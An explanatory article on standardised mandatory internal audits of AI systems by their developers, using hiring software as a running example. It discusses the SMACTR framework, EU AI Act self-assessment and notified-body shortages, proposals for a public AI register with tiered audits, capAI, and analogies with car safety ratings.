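# Standardised mandatory internal audits of AI systems by their developers

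## What is a mandatory internal audit of an AI system?

A mandatory internal audit of an AI system is a structured check that the law requires a developer to carry out on its own product. For example, under a full scheme of mandatory audits, a firm would have to run a prescribed set of tests on its software for ranking job applicants, and file the results with a public authority, before putting the software on the market. One test might measure how often the software shortlists women compared with men. The firm's own staff would do the testing, but the authority would decide what they test and in what form they report it.

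Some of this is already law in the European Union. The EU AI Act of 2024 treats certain uses of AI in employment as high-risk. Its main requirements will bind the makers of such systems from 2 December 2027, a date set by an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). A firm that makes hiring software will then have to assess it against those requirements, and register it, before the first sale. The Act does not set standard tests that every maker of hiring software must run, so employers still could not easily compare products. In *Towards an AI Accountability Policy*, Grabowicz, Byrne and colleagues (2023) propose to fill that gap with mandatory internal audits whose structure and measures a public agency would set.

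### What counts as an audit

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, define an audit of an AI system as a systematic evaluation against predetermined criteria. Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021), in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, describe auditing as a structured process for assessing whether past or present behaviour is consistent with relevant principles, regulations and norms. The hiring firm, for example, conducts an audit when it measures shortlisting rates on a stated set of applications and compares them with a limit that it wrote down beforehand. Both definitions exclude much of what companies publish about their AI. A code of conduct is not an audit, because nobody has yet compared anything with it. Nor is an announcement that the firm has looked into bias and is satisfied.

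An audit also differs from ordinary quality control, because a system can work reliably and still do harm. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020) points out that a power plant can produce electricity reliably while polluting its surroundings. Similarly, engineers who test only for reliability and accuracy will pass hiring software that runs without faults and accurately reproduces past managers' choices, including their prejudices.

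Some definitions of an audit also require independence. The software standard of the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, describes an audit as "an independent evaluation of conformance" to rules and specifications. On a strict reading, a developer's employees can meet this definition only if they are separate from the team that built the product. Raji and colleagues try to ensure this with a dedicated audit team, though they concede that such a team still shares an interest with the people whose work it examines. Grabowicz and colleagues use "audit" and "assessment" as synonyms and are not concerned with this requirement. The choice of word matters little as long as readers do not take "audit" to imply that an outsider was involved.

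### Who runs it, who demands it, who designs it

Three features of an AI audit vary independently: who carries it out, whether the law requires it, and whether someone other than the auditor has set its structure. Discussions of AI auditing tend to conflate them.

Cen and Alur distinguish internal auditors, who belong to the organisation, from auditors whom the organisation hires and from third parties whom it does not hire, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits. The last two groups both do external audits in the broad sense, but a hired firm has a contract that sets its scope and access, while an uninvited researcher has to use what is available. For example, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined the code that the social network X had published for its recommendation system, and found 13 places where the code depends on a model, service, list or setting that X had not released and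 that an internal team could have asked the engineers about.

Whether an audit is mandatory is separate from whether it is internal. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a bias audit of automated tools for employment decisions before first use and every year afterwards, with a public summary. This audit is mandatory but not internal, because an independent auditor has to perform it. The EU's data protection law, by contrast, requires an organisation to assess the risks of certain data processing before it starts, and the organisation typically does so with its own staff. A legal duty alone does not guarantee much. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) points out that the enforcement of internal audits still depends on the goodwill of the organisation that conducts them.

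The structure of an audit gets the least attention, but it matters most for comparing systems. In Canada, for example, federal institutions must complete an impact assessment before they put an automated decision system into production. They all answer the same questionnaire, which has 51 questions about risk and 34 about mitigation.

| Audit | Who runs it | Does the law require it? | Who fixes the structure? |
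|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit as Raji and colleagues describe it | Developer | No | A published framework sets the stages; the developer chooses the tests |
| Bekavac and Mayer on X | Outside researchers | No | The researchers |
| New York City's hiring-tool audit | Independent auditor | Yes | The city prescribes the kind of bias test |
| Canada's impact assessment | Government body that uses the system | Yes | The government, through a questionnaire |
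| Self-assessment under the EU AI Act | Developer | Yes, once the duties apply | The Act sets requirements; the developer largely chooses the tests |
| Proposal by Grabowicz and colleagues | Developer | It would | A public agency |

### The five stages of an internal audit

Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google when they published their framework, give the fullest account of what internal auditors like the hiring firm's would do. The framework is called SMACTR, after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. They illustrate it with two invented projects, a smile detector that triggers the camera in a photo booth and a tool that screens for child abuse. The stakes for the hiring software are somewhere between those of the two projects, and the stages can be applied to it without much trouble.

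During scoping, the product team gives the auditors its requirements document and a statement of the principles the product should respect. The auditors hardly work with the software at this stage. They then write an ethical review of the proposed use and a social impact assessment, which sets out who might be harmed, how, and how badly. They also look at similar products elsewhere. For hiring software, these include systems that Amazon and the recruitment company HireVue disabled after suspicions of discrimination, according to Grabowicz and colleagues. Raji and colleagues want independent experts and members of marginalised groups to take part in the ethical review because they think developers are poorly placed to notice their own assumptions.

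Next, the auditors map how the product was developed and who was responsible for each part. They interview the engineers at length, because decisions that each look sensible can still combine to produce a bad system. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering in which a team lists the ways a design could fail and decides which to address first. The hiring software can fail by ranking a good candidate too low or an unsuitable one too high, and efforts to avoid the first mistake will usually produce more of the second. Raji and colleagues insist that choosing which mistake to tolerate is a question about values that accuracy figures cannot settle.

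In the artifact collection stage, the auditors go through a checklist of documents that should have been produced during development. If any are missing, the auditors can require the product team to write them or do it themselves. One such document is a datasheet, which records where a dataset came from and what it contains, and can reveal a problem before anyone runs a test. In the smile-detector example, the model's dataset of face photographs looked fairly balanced between women and men, but 77.8% of the faces belonged to people aged 45 or under. A hiring model trained on a young company's past applicants might well have too little data on older people too.

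The auditors don't begin the main testing of the software until the fourth stage, when they build inputs to provoke the failures on their list. For the hiring software, they might submit pairs of CVs that differ only in a first name, a graduation date or a two-year break for childcare, and check whether the ranking changes. They then chart each risk by likelihood and severity.

In the reflection stage, auditors compare the results with the expectations set during scoping. Auditors and engineers agree on a plan to fix the problems. The auditors gather all the documentation into a "design history file", an idea from the medical device industry, and write a summary report for the people who will decide on the launch. Their findings can stop a product. In the worked examples, the smile detector could go ahead after developers retrain it on more varied faces and add a screen that asks users for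 permission, whereas the child-abuse tool might stall or be cancelled.

### What a standardised mandate would change

SMACTR is voluntary, and it leaves the important choices to the company. It audits systems against the company's own AI principles, which Raji and colleagues accept as a stopgap "in the absence of more formalized and universal standards". The framework does not cover which systems deserve an audit. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that "high variability in approach is likely" at the testing stage. They also note that an engineering team will want to know how close to equal treatment is close enough, but they give no number.

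None of this is a serious fault in a tool for internal use, but it becomes one when outsiders want to read the results. Suppose two firms sell hiring software and both follow SMACTR faithfully. The first tests for differences between men and women on its own past applicants, while the second tests for differences between ethnic groups on CVs it made up. Both reports are honest and may be thorough, but an employer who compares them learns almost nothing about which product to buy.

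A standardised mandate would take these choices away from the firm. An agency might require every maker of hiring software to report the rate at which its product shortlists women, divided by the rate for men, on the same kind of test data. If a product shortlists 20 of every 100 women and 30 of every 100 men, the figure is about 0.67. US employment regulators have long used 80% as a rule-of-thumb threshold, so 0.67 would attract attention. It would not prove discrimination, though. Grabowicz and colleagues stress that the rule has exceptions and that American courts look instead at explanations and alternatives. A second product with a figure of 0.95 would be useful evidence that an alternative exists.

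A drawback of the mandate is that it would require much less of the hiring firm than the five stages of SMACTR above, and would come closest to requiring only the fourth. Interviews with engineers and arguments about values cannot be reduced to a number in a database, and Raji and colleagues warn against treating metrics as ends in themselves. The internal audits that Grabowicz and colleagues have in mind test only the deployment stage of a system's life, which keeps them cheap enough to run on a large number of systems.

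### Intended use, conformity assessment, registers and model cards

An agency cannot choose tests for a system until it knows what the system is for. Intended use, a concept from medical device regulation, is the specific task and setting for which a developer offers a system. Raji and colleagues give the example of a tongue depressor, which differs from an ice-lolly stick mainly in its stated purpose; likewise, an algorithm for identifying cats carries very different risks once someone uses it to identify tumours. The AI Act's term is "intended purpose". Under the definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, this covers what the developer claims in sales material as well as in the technical documentation, so a firm that advertises its product for ranking applicants would struggle to claim in the manual that it is a document search tool.

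Conformity assessment is the procedure by which a developer shows that a product meets legal requirements before sale. Under the AI Act it takes two main forms. In internal control, the developer checks its own quality management, documentation and design process, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI* sets out. Mökander and colleagues observed that this form, as described in the 2021 draft, is close to what the auditing literature calls an internal audit. In the second form, the assessment is done by a notified body, which is an independent organisation that an EU state has authorised to do this. The European Union's 2026 amendment lists the uses of AI for which states can designate such bodies. The list covers three kinds of biometric system and AI in products already covered by safety law, such as medical devices. It does not include hiring software, so developers of that software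 will do their own assessments.

A register is an official database of AI systems. In the EU, developers must register themselves and their high-risk systems before putting the systems on the market. Most of this information is publicly accessible, according to the European Commission's *Article 71* page. Entries on law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a non-public section, according to the Commission's *Article 49* page. Grabowicz and colleagues want such a register to also include standardised test results and group systems by intended use.

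A natural place to record those results is a model card, a short structured document that describes what a model is for, how its developer tested it and how it performed, including for different groups of people. Margaret Mitchell, later one of the SMACTR team, proposed model cards with colleagues in 2019. Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova note that documents of this kind began as aids for development teams inside technology companies and are now becoming central to compliance with laws such as the AI Act. Regulators and employers choosing between products now have to be able to understand model cards, which were first used to remind engineers of a model's limits.

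### Auditing a system and auditing a company

Accountants use the term "internal audit" differently. In a bank or a large manufacturer, the internal audit function is a permanent unit that reports to the board on whether the company's risk controls work. Raji and colleagues write that its aims in finance are to establish that the organisation's governance operates as intended and that managers keep significant risks at an acceptable level. Its staff can typically see any records and question any people they need to across the organisation.

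The two differ in what the auditors examine. The audit function at the hiring firm would check whether every product is tested before release, whether anyone senior reads the results, and whether last year's faults were fixed. An audit of the software tests whether the current version ranks women below equally qualified men. A company, including a developer of frontier models, can do well on one and badly on the other. Good controls make a discriminatory product less likely, but examining them doesn't measure the product's shortlisting rates.

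The two overlap in places. Mökander and colleagues point out that the AI Act places some requirements on the organisation and others on the system, and the EU's self-assessment accordingly covers the developer's quality management first and then the product's documentation. The internal audits that Grabowicz and colleagues propose concern only the system, so the hiring firm could organise its controls however it liked, as long as it ran the tests and filed the numbers.

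## Why would regulators let developers audit their own systems?

EU legislators let developers audit their own systems for nearly all the high-risk uses that the AI Act lists, including education, employment and law enforcement, even though the firm that makes the hiring software profits when the software passes its audit. *Recital 125*, in the Act's preamble, gives their reasons. They considered outside assessment by notified bodies important for systems this complex and risky, but professional certifiers have their experience in product safety, and AI carries risks of a different nature. An inspector trained to check lift cables, for example, may not know how to tell whether a ranking of CVs is fair. The legislators therefore limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase", with biometric systems, such as face recognition, as the only exception.

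The European Commission had argued along the same lines in 2021, in the explanatory memorandum to its draft of the Act. It thought internal checks could be effective and reasonable if developers also had to document their compliance in full, monitor their products after sale and enter them in a database, and if public authorities enforced the rules strongly once products were on the market. It reasoned that regulation was just beginning, the industry was innovating quickly, and expertise for auditing was "only now being accumulated".

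Self-assessment was popular with the businesses it would apply to. The European Commission's public consultation in 2020 drew 1,215 contributions, 352 of them from companies and business organisations. More than half of the respondents who expressed a view on enforcement wanted self-assessment before sale and enforcement afterwards, and business associations were especially keen.

### Few assessors, many systems

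Assessors are in short supply. A blog post, *The orphan line item* (2026), reported that the EU's database listed no notified bodies for the AI Act as of March 2026, although the post also said that "very few" bodies were fully designated. Team-NB (2025), the association of notified bodies for medical devices, complained that keeping qualified specialists was becoming considerably more expensive. The association also warned that a shortage of reviewers could hinder the whole Act, according to Taylor (2025) in *Euro Roundup*. More recently, Team-NB has said that designation procedures can begin only after the EU and its member states adopt further rules, perhaps in early 2027.

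As a stopgap, the European Union's 2026 amendment lets bodies that already certify products such as medical devices assess the AI in them, under certain conditions. This permission lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it expires in January 2028. The duties for AI in such products begin about six months later, on 2 August 2028, according to *EU AI Act delays some rules, but others take effect* (Salivio, 2026). A body without a full designation when the permission expires would have to stop these assessments just as demand for them rises.

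New EU product laws often start slowly. Regulators could designate notified bodies under the new medical device rules from November 2017, but the first designation that lasted came in May 2019, according to AgencyIQ's *The devil is in the details*. AgencyIQ counted 49 bodies under those rules, compared with a peak of as many as 80 under the old ones. According to a Council of the EU document, the low number of bodies at the start caused bottlenecks in certification. The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, had no notified bodies on 26 June 2026, about two weeks after its rules on them took effect, according to cyberresilienceact.eu (2026).

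Demand is harder to estimate. Mökander and colleagues report that the Commission expected the vast majority of AI systems to pose little or no risk. But even a small share of the AI software on sale in Europe could overwhelm a few dozen certifiers. If the AI Act ended up with 49 bodies, as medical devices did, and each assessed 40 systems a year (an illustrative guess), they would assess 1,960 systems a year in total. Developers also have to repeat the assessment after any substantial modification, and software changes far more often than lifts do.

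Scarcity also affects the authorities who are supposed to check developers afterwards, which weakens it as an argument for self-assessment. The Commission estimated in 2021 that supervision could take between 1 and 25 full-time staff in each member state, or 27 to 675 people across all 27. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most states were behind schedule in naming the responsible authorities a week before the August 2025 deadline. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the EU's AI evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026. In October, Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reported criticism of the Commission over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. The Commission's case for internal checks depended on strong enforcement, which these figures give little reason to expect.

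Self-assessment can also prolong the shortage of outside assessors. Member states cannot designate notified bodies for hiring software under the AI Act, so the Act gives nobody a commercial reason to train assessors for it. Considering a similar shortage in the United States, the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) accepted in its *Recommendations* (2024) that the government might have to delay audit requirements because the audit ecosystem is "still immature", but predicted that requirements would make it mature faster. EU legislators also treated the shortage as temporary, but recital 125 sets no date or test for the end of the "initial phase", which could last a long time if nobody needs to hire an outside assessor.

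### Access to the model, the data and the staff

Developers' access to their own systems gives them a lasting advantage that training outside assessors cannot remove. A developer can run its model on any data it holds, ask the engineer who chose a particular feature why she chose it, and test each new version on the day it is finished. Outside researchers can often do none of this. Bekavac and Mayer, for example, found that parts of X's published code depended on things X had withheld.

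Developers have a legal advantage too. A test for ethnic discrimination usually needs data on ethnicity, which EU law restricts. The AI Act permits developers of high-risk systems to process such data, under strict safeguards, to find and correct bias. The EU's 2026 amendment extends this permission to developers of other systems and to deployers, the organisations that use AI systems. Independent researchers cannot rely on this permission because they are neither developers nor deployers.

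A law can give outside auditors more access than they have now. NTIA's *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024) points out that independent audits already range from "black box" tests, run without the developer's help, to "white box" ones, run with substantial access to the model and the process behind it. But even an auditor with a legal right to see every file has to know which ones to ask for, and the developer's own staff are best able to tell her.

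A developer of hiring software knows its model but may know little about what happens at the companies that buy it. An employer might, for instance, set the software to mark down anyone with a gap in employment, and the 2026 amendment acknowledges that deployers' actions can cause bias as well. The developer should still run the tests on the model, because its access lets it do so more thoroughly than anyone else, but that access doesn't justify giving it the last word on the results.

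### Trade secrets

Self-assessment also keeps a firm's code and data inside the firm. The business group HRPA opposed mandatory third-party audits of AI in employment partly because they might violate intellectual property rights, according to NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024).

Firms tend to give this argument about confidentiality more weight than it deserves. Under the Commission's 2021 proposal, authorities and notified bodies that see confidential information or source code must keep it confidential. There are also technical solutions. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, suggested to NTIA that auditors be allowed to ask only specific questions and never obtain all the underlying data. An auditor could then learn that the hiring software shortlists 20% of women and 30% of men without seeing a single CV or line of code.

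A standardised mandate would require the firm to file figures like these anyway. Outsiders who see a model could still leak information about it, particularly if they also work for the firm's competitors. Outside audits need careful design because of this risk, but it hardly justifies doing without them.

### Responsibility for the product

A more principled argument is that whoever profits from a product should have to show that it is safe. In Recital 125, the developer assesses its system "under its own responsibility". A firm that approves its own software cannot blame a certifier if the software turns out to reject older applicants. NTIA similarly suggested that developers of some high-risk systems might have to support their claims with evidence before release, so that they "shoulder their burden of assuring AI systems from the start".

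But people can be responsible for something without assessing it themselves. Motorists are responsible for driving safely, but they must pass a test marked by someone else. Similarly, a law could hold the hiring firm liable for discrimination no matter who had tested the software.

The argument is stronger as a criticism of outside audits. An outside certifier usually works under a contract with the developer, and *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) notes that scholars have criticised the EU for entrusting assessments to private bodies in this position. One commenter, Farley, told NTIA that market incentives probably favour lax audits, and wanted the government to strengthen auditors' independence. So an outside audit is not necessarily impartial, but the developer has an even stronger interest in a pass than the certifier it pays. If payment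 is the problem, a regulator could change who chooses and pays the certifier.

### The precedent in product law

EU law has long let the makers of many goods declare that their own products meet the legal requirements. The Commission based its model for AI on the New Legislative Framework, a common template for EU product laws. The template contains eight basic procedures, called Modules A to H. Module A, unlike Module B, doesn't require a third party. Companies and authorities therefore already have years of practice with the kind of self-assessment the AI Act uses.

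The precedent may fit high-risk AI less well. Product law tends to require a notified body as the risk rises, although Jacobs and colleagues found exceptions, such as some custom-made medical devices. Legislators classed hiring software as high-risk but gave it a procedure that involves no outside assessor.

Self-assessment also works best when manufacturers have detailed technical standards to check their products against. The standards for AI are late, as the European Union acknowledges in its 2026 amendment to the AI Act. Under the Act, as Jacobs and colleagues explain, developers of biometric systems can generally assess their own systems only if they fully apply harmonised standards or the EU's own common specifications, and must otherwise go to a notified body. Makers of hiring software assess their own systems whether or not any standard exists, which is hard to justify by analogy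 with product law.

Jacobs and colleagues point to another problem with borrowing from older rules. AI in a product's safety component counts as high-risk only if the product itself needs a third-party assessment. If the older rules let the manufacturer declare conformity alone, the AI isn't classed as high-risk, even where it makes the product more dangerous. The EU's newer machinery rules partly close this gap by requiring outside assessment of machinery that relies on self-evolving machine learning for safety functions. The four researchers work for Germany's accreditation body, which monitors certifiers, so they might be expected to favour outside assessment, but anyone can check this point against the text of the Act.

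Mökander and colleagues thought the 2021 draft was a good starting point overall, but they particularly wanted it to strengthen the institutional safeguards around internal checks and replace vague concepts with verifiable criteria. A standardised mandate would partly meet the need for such criteria.

### The disagreement in the United States

NTIA asked for public comments before it wrote its report, and commenters disagreed about self-assessment. The Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives of large companies, wanted policymakers to "encourage self-assessments by internal teams" and opposed uniform requirements for third-party assessments. TechNet, a technology industry group, called mandatory independent audits premature. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents health insurers, thought third-party audits were not yet a mature way to detect bias.

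Most of these groups defended voluntary self-assessment, which is much weaker than a legal duty to audit. BSA, a software industry association, came closer to supporting such a duty. It wanted the law to require impact assessments from both developers and deployers, which NTIA recorded as an alternative to independent audits.

On the other side, Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC, three groups that campaign for tighter regulation of technology companies, rejected any regime that relies mainly on auditing. They argued that in practice such regimes "tend to further empower industry leaders, overburden small businesses" and make it harder for regulators to enforce the law. They objected particularly to internal audits, but also to audits by contractors whom the developer hires.

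The objection to internal audits is strongest when companies choose their own tests, because a large developer can then shape what counts as a good audit. If an agency sets the tests, the developer loses much of that power. The burden on small businesses is harder to avoid, since a start-up has to run the same tests as a company with a compliance department.

NTIA wanted a mix of internal and independent evaluations. It valued a developer's own assessment partly because independent evaluators could verify it, if the developer let them see it. It also recommended that federal agencies require independent evaluations and inspections of high-risk systems as needed. For the hiring software, this could mean that the firm's engineers run the tests, since they will always have the best access to the model, and that an outsider checks their work once enough people know how to do such checks.

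## How would a scheme of standardised internal audits work?

Grabowicz and colleagues would divide auditing between developers and a public agency. Developers would run a standard set of tests on every consequential system they sell, the agency would run further automated tests on some of them, and its inspectors would examine a few in depth. The results would go into a public register, where an employer choosing hiring software could compare products. The scheme began in 2023 as a plan for one federal register in the United States, and its designers revised it in 2025 and 2026.

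### Registering the hiring tool

The firm that makes the hiring software first tells the agency what the software is for, and the agency then decides how risky that use is. Grabowicz and colleagues borrow this order from the US Food and Drug Administration, which assigns a medical device to a risk class only after its manufacturer has stated the intended use. For the AI Act, by contrast, legislators listed the high-risk uses in advance, and a developer checks whether its product's use is on the list. Grabowicz and colleagues prefer the American order because people keep finding new uses for AI that no list could foresee.

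Hiring software would count as high-risk because employment law already protects the people it ranks. For important decisions that no such law covers, the agency could set a threshold based on how many people a system affects. A limited-risk product would need only a register entry and a declared use, so that the agency can confirm it isn't high-risk. Minimal-risk software would not be registered.

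Sorting products into risk classes could become a bottleneck. A product can go on sale only if it is in the register or the minimal-risk class. If the agency checks every claim to minimal risk, it has to review far more software than the register will hold. If it accepts these claims unchecked, the hiring firm could describe its product as a document search tool and skip the audit.

Once the product is in the register, the firm's advertising has to match the entry. Each employer that installs the software also gets an entry, so that the agency can check whether the software is being used as declared. An employer that bought the software to rank applicants and then used it to choose people for redundancy would be outside the declared use. Applicants would receive a link to the product's entry. This is a lot of paperwork for a scheme that its designers describe as minimal, since a product installed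 by 500 employers would need 500 further entries.

### Three tiers of audit

| | Internal audit | Automated audit | External audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | Developer | The agency's server, connected to the developer's model | Agency |
| What leads to it | Registration | The developer wants a certificate, or the agency wants to verify a claim | Evidence or well-founded suspicion of wrongdoing |
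| What it covers | The finished system | The finished system | Every stage of development and use |
| What the public sees | An AI card with the results | A certificate | A summary |
| Main costs | The developer's staff time | The agency's server and test data | The agency's inspectors and the developer's record-keeping |

The agency decides what the internal audit contains. For hiring software, it might prescribe a measure of accuracy, the ratio of women's to men's shortlisting rates, and the effect of details such as a postcode on the ranking. The firm runs the tests and files the results, which fill in the product's AI card. Since every maker of hiring software reports the same measures, the register can show where each product stands among its competitors, for example in the top 5% for accuracy. Grabowicz and colleagues want the agency to develop the structure of these cards with industry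 and to update it as research advances. Working with industry should keep the tests practical, but it also gives large developers a way to influence them.

In an automated audit, the firm connects its model to the agency's server. The firm specifies what kind of input the model takes, the server sends a series of real or invented CVs, and the model returns its decisions. The code and the training data stay with the firm. The firm knows what the session will test but hasn't seen the CVs, so it can't easily prepare the model for them. Good results earn a certificate, which might state that the product is among the best 12% of its kind for equal treatment. The certificates are mainly meant to give developers something to compete for. Grabowicz and colleagues list checking the internal audit's figures as a secondary purpose.

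External audits are for questions that nobody can answer from a model's outputs alone. Suppose the register shows that one hiring product gives far more weight to postcodes than its competitors do. The postcode may be a proxy for ethnicity, or it may reflect how far people would have to commute. To find out, an inspector has to see how the firm trained the model. Grabowicz and colleagues therefore propose that developers of high-risk systems keep the source code, data, parameters and random seeds from training, so that the agency can reproduce every step. The full findings would stay confidential.

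A product can move from the cheapest kind of audit to the most expensive if its figures look unusual compared with those of similar products, or if the agency's server gets different results from those the firm filed. A firm with ordinary figures might never meet an inspector.

Each additional product costs the agency little, because the developer pays its own staff to run the internal audit. But before developers can run any audits, the agency has to collect test data for every intended use, which the proposal's designers admit is slow and expensive. The expense is easier to justify for hiring software, which has many competing products, than for a specialised use with only two.

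### Is the internal audit compulsory?

The scheme can cover the whole market only if developers have to take part, but the proposal is inconsistent about whether they do. Its main text describes internal audits as "most useful as obligatory audits", while an appendix on test data calls them voluntary. Mandatory audits fit the rest of the design better, since every consequential system is supposed to have an AI card that reports the results of its internal audit.

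If filing is voluntary, a firm will be much keener to file a shortlisting ratio of 0.95 than one of 0.67. If half the cards are blank, a blank card is a poor warning, because an employer can't tell a discriminatory product from one made by a start-up with no staff to spare for an audit.

Automated audits have a similar weakness if they are voluntary, as Grabowicz and colleagues suggest they can be. Voluntary audits suit a scheme that rewards good products with certificates, but they are less suited to verifying filed results, because a firm that had invented its figures would be the least likely to connect its model to the agency's server. The agency would then have to rely on external audits, which are meant to be rare, to catch that firm.

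In January 2026, Buckley and colleagues published a revision that loosens the duty further. Every developer of a consequential system previously had to assess it, whereas under the revision an AI office "may permit" developers to assess their own systems. An office that distrusts developers could presumably insist on automated tests instead, and the revision puts more emphasis on these.

Buckley and colleagues mainly add ways for countries to exchange results. The revised scheme has a catalogue of measures, programmes for assessing systems and shared identifiers, all modelled on financial reporting. A company can have a single 20-character code, the Legal Entity Identifier, that financial authorities around the world recognise. With something similar for AI, offices in Canada and Ireland could tell that they hold results for the same version of the same hiring software, even if only one country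 required figures on ethnicity. Buckley and colleagues expect regulators to keep disagreeing about what AI systems should do and want a common format that works despite this.

This flexibility makes it more important to know who produced each figure. If one office lets the seller test its own hiring software and another runs the tests on the office's server, their registers may hold different results for the same product. An employer should have more confidence in a ratio of 0.85 measured by the office than in a ratio of 0.90 reported by the seller, so the register needs to state who ran each test.

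### capAI: standard questions without standard measures

Floridi, Holweg and colleagues (2022) designed *capAI*, a standard procedure for the self-assessment that the AI Act requires. They wrote it because the draft Act required developers to assess their systems but gave no detailed guidance on how. Jacobs and colleagues name it as one of the few works on a specific conformity assessment procedure rather than on the system as a whole.

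The main part of capAI is the internal review protocol, a checklist of 40 items that covers a system from design to retirement. Each item specifies who should answer it and what evidence they should supply. At the hiring firm, a senior manager would describe the company's values, a project manager would document the training data, and the product owner would explain how users can complain. Only six of the 40 items go to the data scientist who leads the technical work. The protocol is therefore much broader than the internal audits proposed by Grabowicz and colleagues. For example, testing the system on CVs could not reveal that the firm has no plan for updating its model or for disposing of applicants' records when it withdraws the product.

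However, the firm sets its own performance criteria. The checklist has one item at the design stage on whether the firm has defined them, and three later items on whether the model meets them in training, testing and operation. The hiring firm could decide that a shortlisting ratio of 0.6 is acceptable, measure 0.67 and truthfully complete the checklist. The protocol requires only a short description of performance on protected attributes such as sex.

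Little of this reaches the public. The protocol is confidential, although a firm might have to produce it in a lawsuit. A second document, the summary datasheet, goes into the EU database. It covers the 12 items that the draft Act required for registration, including the product's name, its intended purpose and the countries where it is on sale, but it has no field for test results. The third document, the external scorecard, is optional and describes the system's purpose, values, data and governance. In the worked example in *capAI*, an invented company lists fairness among its values and states that its recommender system uses customers' gender and age, but the scorecard does not show whether women and men get different recommendations.

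Floridi and colleagues suggest adding a numerical risk score to the scorecard, and they promise an assessment that is "independent, comparable, quantifiable, and accountable". The claim of comparability is the hardest to accept, because two makers of hiring software that follow capAI will have answered the same questions but, as with SMACTR, each will have chosen its own tests and limits. capAI therefore wouldn't help an employer choose between the two products, though it would help a conscientious firm organise its work and give an inspector an orderly file to read.

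### Publishing results instead of setting a pass mark

Grabowicz and colleagues need the results to be public because their scheme relies heavily on publication, rather than a pass mark, to improve AI systems. The agency sets no minimum ratio for hiring software. The register is meant "to encourage good AI designs, rather than to penalize bad designs". Employers see the figures and choose the better product, so its competitors have to improve or lose customers.

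Publishing audit results has advantages over setting a pass mark. Developers have little reason to improve a product further once it has passed, but they do have a reason when a competitor publishes a better figure. The agency also does not have to decide how much inequality is acceptable, a decision that would be contested and might well be wrong for some jobs.

Published figures could also matter in court. Under US employment law, a rejected applicant can begin by showing that an employer's method disadvantages, say, women. The employer may reply that it needs the method to find competent staff. The applicant can still win by identifying another method that would serve the employer as well and disadvantage women less. In practice, applicants can hardly ever do this because they don't know what else is on the market, but a register could give them that information.

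Buckley and colleagues illustrate the point with three invented hiring systems of comparable accuracy, one of which treats groups much less equally than the others. They conclude that US law would make that system's procedure illegal. This conclusion is too strong, because a court would have to decide whether the alternatives suited the employer's own vacancies and applicants, which may differ from the agency's test data. Federal agencies may also be less willing to act on the register's figures than the original proposal assumed. As Buckley and colleagues note, an executive order of April 2025 seeks to end the use of this kind of liability "in all contexts", although it can't repeal the statute.

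A weakness of ranking products against each other is that a poor product can come first. If the five hiring products on the market have shortlisting ratios of 0.50, 0.55, 0.58, 0.61 and 0.67, the developer of the last could advertise it as the best available, although it falls well short of the 80% rule of thumb. The register would have to show the ratios as prominently as the rankings. Even then, an employer that needs software this month will buy one of the five, because no better product is available.

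### What car safety ratings suggest

The proposal's designers draw an analogy with car safety, where test results have been published for decades. The European programme, Euro NCAP, released its first results in February 1997. Before then, according to WardsAuto, carmakers ran their own crash tests, which were not standardised, and kept the results to themselves. Buyers could not compare cars, and employers who buy hiring software today are in much the same position.

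The first ratings had quick effects. According to the AA, a British motoring organisation, the Rover 100's maker withdrew it from sale within months of its one-star rating. The car was an old design, so the rating may only have hastened its withdrawal. The Volvo S40 is a better example. Carmakers had claimed that the tests were too severe for any car to earn four stars, but the S40 did so five months later. The European Commission describes manufacturers as very hostile at first, but several later advertised their stars.

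The Commission's figures also suggest that cars with three or four stars are about 30% safer in real collisions with other cars than those with two stars or no rating. This shows that the tests measure differences in safety, but it doesn't show that publishing the ratings made cars safer. SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, considers the net effect of Euro NCAP hard to quantify, because there are hardly any data on how the ratings are distributed across the cars on the road, and because all cars have become safer over the same decades. New legal requirements also came in during this period.

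An important difference between Euro NCAP and the proposal is that Euro NCAP, as it emphasises, is an independent organisation and does its own testing. A closer precedent comes from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, which asked carmakers whether their vehicles had four driver-assistance features, such as automatic braking before an imminent crash. According to NHTSA's *Request Letter*, it would recommend a vehicle on its website if the manufacturer's own data showed that a feature met the criteria in NHTSA's test procedure. This is very close to a standardised internal audit, because the regulator set the test, the company supplied the results, and the public saw the outcome.

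However, the public saw only a recommendation, not how well each feature had performed. When NHTSA added four more features to the programme, the carmakers' association asked it to delay the changes by at least a year, citing a lack of comparative ratings for consumers among its reasons (NHTSA, 2025). The association had an interest in delay, but its complaint supports publishing the hiring software's actual ratio rather than a tick.

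A published result can also give buyers too much confidence in a company. In May 2026, Tesla's Model Y became the first car to pass NHTSA's new tests, which cover features such as lane keeping and blind spot warnings. At the time, the agency was investigating 3.2 million Teslas over crashes involving the company's more advanced self-driving system, as The Next Web (2026) reported. The tests did not cover that system. A hiring firm could similarly advertise an excellent result for its CV ranking while selling an untested tool that scores video interviews.

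The biggest problem with the analogy is that people who buy a safe car protect themselves and their families, whereas an employer that buys fair hiring software protects strangers. Job applicants are more like pedestrians than drivers. Euro NCAP tested cars for pedestrian safety too, but carmakers improved their designs slowly, partly because the changes were expensive and affected styling. In 2009, Euro NCAP introduced an overall rating that required a minimum pedestrian protection score for a car to do well, and designs then improved noticeably.

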